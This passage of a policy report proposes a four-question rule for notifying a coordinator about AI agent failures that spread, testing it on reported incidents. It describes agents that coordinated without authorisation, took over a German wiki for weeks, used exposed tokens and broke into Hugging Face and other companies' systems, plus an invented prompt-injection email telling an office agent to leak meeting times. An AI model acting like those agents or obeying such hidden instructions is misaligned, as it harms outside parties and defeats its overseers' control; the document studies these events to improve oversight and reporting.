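If someone is deliberately misdirecting agents, a detailed public report may teach others to do the same, as a report on a software flaw can. That risk strengthens the case for borrowing embargoes and Traffic Light Protocol labels from security teams rather than publishing details as freely as health agencies do. It is a poor reason to withhold a private warning, because the warning can leave out the method.

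Case definitions and CVE records are of little use for interaction failures. When pricing agents push up margins while working as designed, there is no pathogen to test for and no flaw to assign a CVE number. Statistical alarms are more promising, because a count can reveal a change before anyone can explain it. Gomez and colleagues recommend a method from finance, where companies track fraud losses and escalate when the losses exceed a set tolerance.

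Gomez and colleagues tried their eight-step test on ten documented incidents. It worked well for sudden, severe events but less well for harm that accumulates. For example, thousands of people used the Grok chatbot to make sexualised images of others without consent, at a peak of about 6,700 images an hour. The test rated this harm as severe only after the images were grouped together. EU rules already require financial companies to combine incidents that share a root cause, but Gomez and colleagues found no working equivalent in the EU AI Act or California's law.

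A tolerance is useful only if someone knows the normal level. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, applied disease-surveillance statistics to 75 self-driving-car incidents from the AI Incident Database. Reports appeared an average of 170 days after the event, and 57% of months had no incidents. The researchers concluded that the statistics could inform a panel of experts but not replace it. They also had access to the collision and mileage reports that California requires from companies testing self-driving cars. Nobody studying agents has equivalent data, which is another reason to collect figures on agents' use along with reports of their failures.

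### The case against both models

A critic could argue that disease and vulnerability reporting are the wrong starting point, because health departments and CERTs track things that change little as they spread. The tenth measles patient has nearly the same virus as the first, and the Log4j flaw is the same in every product that contains it. AI agents can reword a message or try a new method at every step, so a report on one failure may not help anyone recognise later ones.

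A critic could also argue that reports would overwhelm whoever has to read them. Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* cites an account of tens of thousands of incidents of similar misbehaviour by the leading labs' products. Companies might then do more good by spending the money for reporting on containing agents and stopping them automatically.

This is a strong argument against copying the older systems' deadlines and case definitions, but a weaker one against copying the rest. Annex 2 would have made the unexplained pneumonia notifiable before any laboratory identified a virus. A failure that spreads quickly can also follow weeks of warning signs, as the July intrusion did, so people can have time to warn others even through a slow process. Automatic controls would work better if providers told one another what to look for. A coordinator that grouped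 incidents by cause would have far fewer than tens of thousands of problems to investigate.

The critic's argument is strongest for interaction failures, where there may be no one with a reason to send the first report, however well legislators write the duty to report.

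## A notification rule for spreading agent failures, tested on real incidents

The person deciding whether to send the first report of a failure must often do so within hours and without knowing the cause, so a workable threshold has to depend on things that person can see. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, fully describe the eight-step test that had trouble with harm that accumulates. They published it in April 2026, three months before the Hugging Face intrusion, so they could not have fitted their criteria to that case.

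### Which triggers worked in the stress test

The researchers began with 27 features of an incident that might matter. They dropped those that did not affect the decision to notify, had no precedent in other fields or would be too hard to establish in time. For example, they excluded intent because investigators can rarely determine it early, and the International Health Regulations also make no distinction between natural and deliberate outbreaks.

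An assessor applies the eight remaining criteria in order. The assessor first asks whether AI helped cause the event and whether the event is in scope, then checks it against a short list of events that escalate at once and looks for related incidents. The next three criteria are the severity of the harm, its spread across borders and whether it is irreversible. The last covers near misses. The assessment leads to an international response, an alert or no action. A notification duty needs a lower threshold, since a coordinator may want to know about many events that don't call for an international response.

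The team then applied the criteria to ten documented incidents and variants of each. Five incidents led to escalation, two to alerts and three to no action. The criteria worked best for sudden events with a clear chain of causes, such as the hacking campaign in which state-linked attackers used Claude.

The near-miss criterion worked best for incidents that could have done much more harm than they did. Security researchers found an exposed database at Moltbook, the social network for agents, and got into it in under three minutes. It held about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. Their warning ended the exposure within hours, so the actual harm was rated only 2 or 3 on a five-point scale, while the potential harm was rated 4 or 5. A test based on actual harm would have missed the case. The near-miss criterion produced an alert because it covers failures that would have caused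 severe harm and could also affect other developers' systems.

Severity was a poor guide in two cases, the Grok images and psychological harm among chatbot users. Neither reached "severe" in any single category of harm, although regulators in twelve jurisdictions had opened investigations into the images. The paper is inconsistent about why the Grok case still escalated. One passage attributes the escalation to the combined severity of the images and another to their spread across borders, so it is unclear which trigger would apply to a similar case.

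Triggers based on patterns need data that no single developer has. Gomez and colleagues propose grouping incidents that share a technical cause such as a model or dataset, incidents where different models show the same behaviour, and incidents with the same setting or attacker. When an incident comes in, a provider can reliably check only for a shared technical cause. To learn that other companies' models have started to behave the same way, it would need those companies' reports.

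Some patterns would not show up even in a complete pool of developers' data. A Russian influence campaign in the test set left no signal in any developer's systems. Intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors found it.

Ten incidents are too few to rank the criteria with confidence, and other assessors might have judged the incidents differently. The small sample matters less for the finding most important to a notification rule, which is that developers often can't see the harm their models do elsewhere. If a rule requires notification only after harm is confirmed, developers may never get the information they need to report. Gomez and colleagues recommend triggers based on what developers can observe, such as a model's behaviour and the state of their own systems.

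They also found that no binding AI rule requires companies to report near misses on their own. Similarly, Sidhu and colleagues report that the OECD and the EU AI Act define incidents by harm that has happened, while broader definitions include events that could have caused it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an assessment of AI governance, now rates near-miss coverage as a separate criterion for incident reporting.

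### An illustrative rule

The rule below applies these findings to failures that can spread between agents. It is an invented example, not a draft of any law, and takes its form from Annex 2, the flowchart that states use to decide what to tell WHO. An organisation with evidence that an AI agent was involved in an unintended event asks four questions:

1. Has the failure reached a system outside the observer's control?
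2. Can it continue without new human action?
3. Is its cause unknown or unusual?
4. Is serious harm plausible?

Two yes answers require a notice to a coordinator within 24 hours.

An affected party can answer yes to the first question if the failure came from someone else's agent, since that agent runs on a system the affected party doesn't control. The second question is whether the failure can outlast the task in which someone noticed it, for example because a false message stays where other agents will read it. If the question were only whether the agent keeps working, nearly every failure would get a yes, because agents normally run without help. "Don't know" counts as no, except in the third question, where an unknown cause counts as yes.

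The 24 hours start when someone in the organisation sees the facts behind two yes answers, whether or not that person understands their importance. An automated alert also starts the 24 hours, even if nobody reads it for a day. Otherwise a company could avoid the deadline by ignoring its own monitoring.

| Party | Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Source provider | Warn the affected parties it knows of | Immediately |
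| Source provider | Notify the coordinator and preserve logs | 24 hours |
| Source provider | List every outside service its agents reached | 72 hours |
| Affected party | Notify the coordinator, even if it can't identify the source | 24 hours |
| Hosting platform | Notify the coordinator, and pass any warning on to the account holders concerned | 24 hours for each |
| Coordinator | Compare the notice with others and warn everyone else it finds exposed | 24 hours from receipt |

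A deployer has the same duty as an affected party and must also tell its own provider. Members of the public may report but don't have to.

The first notice need only include what someone saw and when, which agents and models were involved, and which outside systems they contacted, as far as the reporter knows. An explanation of the cause follows within 30 days. The case stays open until the affected parties agree it has ended, much as a country can't close an EU health alert alone. A repair by the source provider therefore doesn't close the case while the failure continues elsewhere.

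Only the fourth question mentions harm, so the 24-hour notice already covers many near misses. Providers would also send a monthly list of other events that could have caused serious harm but for which only one answer was yes. That list would go to a separate body with no power to fine them.

Abraham and colleagues suggest deadlines that depend on severity, from 24 hours for the worst incidents to 15 days for the mildest. That makes sense for harm that doesn't spread. The illustrative rule sets a single deadline for all spreading failures, because the severity of such a failure on the first day is a poor guide to its severity on the fifteenth.

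### The rule applied to five cases

Four of the cases below are real, and the fifth is an invented but ordinary prompt injection. An office assistant agent reads an email with hidden instructions to send the week's meeting times to a stranger, and a filter blocks the outgoing message.

| Case | Outside system? | Can continue? | Unknown or unusual cause? | Serious harm plausible? | Notice due |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
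| An OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, about 26 May | Yes | Yes, other agents can read the messages | Yes | Unclear | About 27 May |
| OpenAI learns of the German wiki, perhaps 22 June | Yes | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | 23 June |
| OpenAI opens a security incident, 5 July | Not known | Yes, agents had created lasting access | Yes | Yes | 6 July |
| Hugging Face detects the intrusion, by 16 July | Yes, it came from outside | Yes | Yes, source unknown | Yes | 17 July at the latest |
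| Blocked prompt injection | No | No | No | No | None |

The prompt injection would stay below the threshold even if it did some damage. If the filter had failed and the agent had sent out payroll records, the fourth answer would change to yes, but the failure would still be confined to one agent and have a familiar cause. The firm might then have to give notice under data protection law, which already has a 72-hour deadline, a named authority and fines. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) treats these as the marks of a mature system. If the hidden text had also told the agent to forward the email to all its contacts, and their agents had obeyed, the first two answers would be yes and the four-question rule would apply.

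In the wiki case, the rule avoids an argument about labels because its four questions have the same answers whichever label a company prefers. OpenAI classed the takeover as misalignment but followed a traditional security playbook in the Hugging Face case, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The article disputes OpenAI's statement that misalignment has no clear reporting standard, since the company had signed the EU's Code of Practice.

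The wiki's edit history alone was enough to show that something was wrong. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports roughly 17,000 posts on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Stanciuc's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (2026) reports more than 15,000 edits. Either number would have triggered a very simple alert on edit volume. But the moderator took the first posts for spam, and it would be unreasonable to fine a volunteer for failing to recognise an AI incident. The duty to notify would fall on OpenAI and any company that hosted the site.

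The answers for late May depend most on hindsight. The OpenAI team had seen enough to answer yes to the first three questions, but its members would first have had to think of the event as an incident. OpenAI now plans to escalate internally when agents coordinate without authorisation or try to get around boundaries or other companies' security controls. A team that saw the same thing today should therefore at least tell its colleagues.

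All four real cases have at least three yes answers, so they would also have met a stricter threshold of three. The lower threshold allows for uncertainty about an answer. If the May team had been unsure whether the internet access counted as reaching an outside system, a rule that needed three yes answers would not have required a notification.

These results are weak evidence that the rule would work in general, because anyone writing the questions now already knows how the cases ended. A fair test would also need a large sample of ordinary agent failures, most of which companies never publish.

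### What each starting point would have changed in July

The table shows when a 24-hour deadline would end if counted from different starting points, and compares those times with OpenAI's notice to Hugging Face on 20 July.

| Event that starts the clock | Notice due | Compared with 20 July |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI connects the two incidents, 20 July | 21 July | 1 day later |
| Alert that leads OpenAI to the intrusion, 19 July | 20 July | Same day |
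| Hugging Face publishes its disclosure, 16 July | 17 July | 3 days earlier |
| OpenAI opens a security incident, 5 July | 6 July | 14 days earlier |
| OpenAI's team sees the messages, about 26 May | About 27 May | 54 days earlier |

A 24-hour deadline counted from discovery would not have shortened the delay, and even a one-hour limit would have saved only hours.

A notice from Hugging Face might have helped, even though the company didn't know who had attacked it. By 20 July its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server. If they had it by 17 July and put it in a notice, a coordinator could have called OpenAI that day. OpenAI was asking Hugging Face the same day whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. The call would have come four days after the intrusion ended, but it might still have stopped agents from breaking further into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July.

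The notice due on 6 July would have come before the break-ins at other companies. Read alone, though, it would have looked like a report about flawed software, and OpenAI sent JFrog a report of that kind that day anyway. The notice would have meant more to a coordinator that already had one from May. The coordinator would have had both descriptions on file, whereas the leaders of OpenAI's response did not know what their colleagues had seen.

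The May notice offered the most time, but its value would have depended on the follow-up. OpenAI's investigation later found that agents had used six exposed Hugging Face tokens on 26 May. If OpenAI had been required to list, within 72 hours, the outside services its agents had reached, it would probably have discovered this token use by the end of the month, and the coordinator would have known to warn Hugging Face. Hugging Face could then have searched for other exposed customer credentials, though nobody can know whether it would have found the ones that agents used in July. OpenAI has found no evidence that the May and July events were connected.

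Better monitoring would have given less warning. OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents entered Hugging Face. A notice sent 24 hours after that alert might have arrived only shortly before the agents did. OpenAI's new procedure is stricter in one respect, because it expects staff to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. A pause would protect others better than a notice if the agents have not yet left anything on outside systems.

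### A deadline measured against the speed of spread

Suppose a failure doubles every 12 hours. After *t* hours, the number of affected agents has grown by a factor of

2^(*t* ÷ 12).

| Time before the notice | Doublings | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 2 | 4-fold |
| 72 hours | 6 | 64-fold |
| 15 days | 30 | About 1.1 billion-fold |

The failure would run out of agents before reaching the last figure, so that figure isn't a forecast. In a network of 100,000 agents, a single case could spread to all of them in 17 doublings, or eight and a half days. A company with a 15-day deadline could wait until the failure had reached every agent and still report on time.

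Any delay before the reporting clock starts gives the failure more time to grow. If a company needs three days to recognise an incident and then has 24 hours to report it, the failure grows 256-fold over those four days. The illustrative rule also leaves time for growth, because it gives the reporter 24 hours and the coordinator another 24, which allows 16-fold growth before the coordinator's warning goes out. That is why the source provider must immediately warn the affected parties it already knows of.

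The 12-hour doubling time is hypothetical. A notice after 72 hours would have been early enough for the wiki takeover, which went on for weeks. But the person who sends the first notice rarely knows whether the failure will spread quickly or slowly.

### Too many notices

Suppose that organisations check 10,000 agent failures against the rule in a year, and 20 of them are spreading failures that matter. The rule's sensitivity is the share of those 20 that it flags. At 90% sensitivity, it produces 18 useful notices and misses two failures. Its specificity is the share of the other 9,980 that it correctly leaves alone. At 95% specificity, it wrongly flags 5% of them:

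9,980 × 0.05 = 499 false notices.

| Specificity | Useful notices | False notices | Share of notices that are useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 18 | 499 | 3.5% |
| 99% | 18 | 100 | 15% |
| 99.5% | 18 | 50 | 26% |

Even at 99.5% specificity, about three in four notices are false, because failures that matter are rare among the candidates. A critic could reasonably say that an office will stop reading carefully if only one notice in 29 is useful.

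The answer depends on the number of notices. At 95% specificity the coordinator would receive 517 notices a year, or about ten a week, which a small team could read. If the 10,000 candidates arrived every week instead, the same rule would produce 517 notices a week, and the critic would be right. Annex 2 had much worse specificity in the trial on past events but remains usable because states send few notices.

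The coordinator can also check notices before it warns anyone. If a short call to the reporter eliminates 90% of the false notices, their number falls from 499 to about 50, the same as under a rule with 99.5% specificity. This is easier than writing a perfect threshold, because the caller can ask about anything unclear. The coordinator will sometimes dismiss a real failure, so it should keep dismissed notices and compare new ones with them.

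Pressure to reduce the number of notices could lead legislators back to a threshold of confirmed harm. That would sharply cut false notices, but it would also have eliminated every notice before the July break-ins. Judging by the four real cases, requiring three yes answers would be a less damaging way to cut notices.

### Safe harbours and penalties

Companies would object that a notice could be used as evidence against them. The Next Web cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders knew about the wiki for weeks and kept it hidden while they dealt with the Hugging Face case. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company's legal team had not discouraged an investigation. Whatever OpenAI's reasons were, a company already answering for one incident has little to gain from voluntarily reporting another.

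A safe harbour for agent failures could bar courts and regulators from using the notice itself as evidence, as CIRCIA does for cyber incidents, though the same facts could still be proved from logs and witnesses. To qualify, a company would have to send an honest notice on time and preserve its logs. The notice would not release the company from responsibility for the damage, and an affected party could still sue. Abraham and colleagues suggest going further for near misses, with liability protection or regulatory credit for firms that disclose them.

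Protection works better in combination with penalties. Suppose a notice costs a company $2 million in lost business and legal fees. A company that stays silent avoids that cost but faces a fine if someone finds out. If *q* is the chance of discovery, then

expected cost of silence = *q* × fine.

| | Notice costs $2 million | Safe harbour cuts the cost to $500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine of $1 million | Silence is always cheaper | Reporting is cheaper if *q* is above 50% |
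| Fine of $15 million | Reporting is cheaper if *q* is above 13% | Reporting is cheaper if *q* is above 3% |

In this example, California's maximum fine of $1 million for a single violation would never be enough on its own to justify giving notice. The calculation leaves out another reason to report, which is that a company may lose customers when a hidden incident comes to light.

Duties on affected parties and hosting platforms raise *q*, because a source provider can't be sure that nobody else has reported the same event. These duties may be the most effective part of enforcement, since a regulator can't practically inspect every agent's logs but can ask why only one side sent a notice. To keep reporters from hesitating, the regulator should penalise late, missing or knowingly false notices, but not notices that turn out to be mistaken.

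Companies can also report incidents without a law requiring it. Benton writes that the wiki case prompted OpenAI to admit that its incident reporting needed to improve. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports on behaviour it had seen in the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, add that the company was introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues.

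Reports covering six months can help other developers train and test their models, but they may come much too late for anyone whose systems an agent has reached. The company also sets its own rules. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws would not cover these events and that expanding those laws would be more durable than voluntary disclosure. Gomez and colleagues likewise think developers are unlikely to share interaction logs and internal safety records with an incident registry unless the law requires it.

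### Keeping notices from helping attackers

Every notice creates another copy of sensitive information, and a coordinator that receives them all is an attractive target. The illustrative rule reduces this risk by requiring little information at first. The coordinator needs to know that agents are using stolen credentials for a certain service, but not the credentials themselves or how the agents got them. The source provider can keep the technical details and release them only to those who need them for a repair.

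Some warnings will still reveal information that an attacker could use. If the coordinator tells 50 companies to check for a certain kind of message on public websites, one of them may leak the warning, and whoever controls the agents may change tactics. When agents are acting on their own, as in July, there may be no attacker to tip off, but agents that can read the web might find a public notice. The coordinator should therefore send early warnings privately. The law should also forbid the coordinator from passing notices to intelligence services for their own operations, which the experts worried could happen under the Cyber Resilience Act.

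### One notice for several countries

A single failure can involve a provider in California, a hosting platform in Germany and account holders in a dozen other countries. Companies fear having to send each government a different form by a different deadline while they are still trying to stop the damage.

In most places, though, the problem today is that no rule exists. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* contains 105 records on serious-incident reporting. Only 27 describe provisions that require or recommend a report, and the other 78 are for cases where the study confirmed there was no such provision. Across the study's four areas of AI governance, Australia has 45 provisions and the United Kingdom has 44, but each has only two on incident reporting. Countries that have not yet written a rule could still agree on a common form, and the study cites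 a recommendation from CSET researchers that governments make reporting formats mandatory.

A company could file one notice through a single entry point, which would forward it to each authority entitled to receive it. The EU's platform for software vulnerabilities already works this way among its member states. A short notice filed within 24 hours would also meet the 72-hour and 15-day deadlines used elsewhere, as long as the authorities there accept it as a first report.

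Countries would find it easier to agree on deadlines and forms than on penalties and safe harbours. China's limits on sharing unpublished software flaws abroad, and privacy laws in many places, may restrict what a notice can contain. A first notice that leaves out users' data and the technical details of flaws would avoid most of these conflicts. Without agreement on safe harbours, a company protected in one country could have its notice used against it in another, so the entry point should let the reporter choose which authorities receive more than the basic facts.

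### Small developers

A start-up with five employees can't staff a response team day and night. The first notice should therefore be short enough to finish in an hour, fines should depend on revenue, and firms unsure of the answers should have a telephone number to call. A firm that wrongly reported ten events a year would spend about ten hours on those reports. Exempting small firms altogether would be risky, because a failure can spread from a small provider's agent as easily as from a large one's.

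The rule could also discourage firms from looking for incidents, since they have to report only the ones they see. Large developers can reasonably be required to monitor their agents around the clock. A duty to keep basic logs would cost small developers much less and let the coordinator reconstruct events after someone else reported them. Gomez and colleagues found that the relevant data in the Moltbook case belonged to the platform's operator, not a model developer, so the logging duty would have to cover small platforms too.
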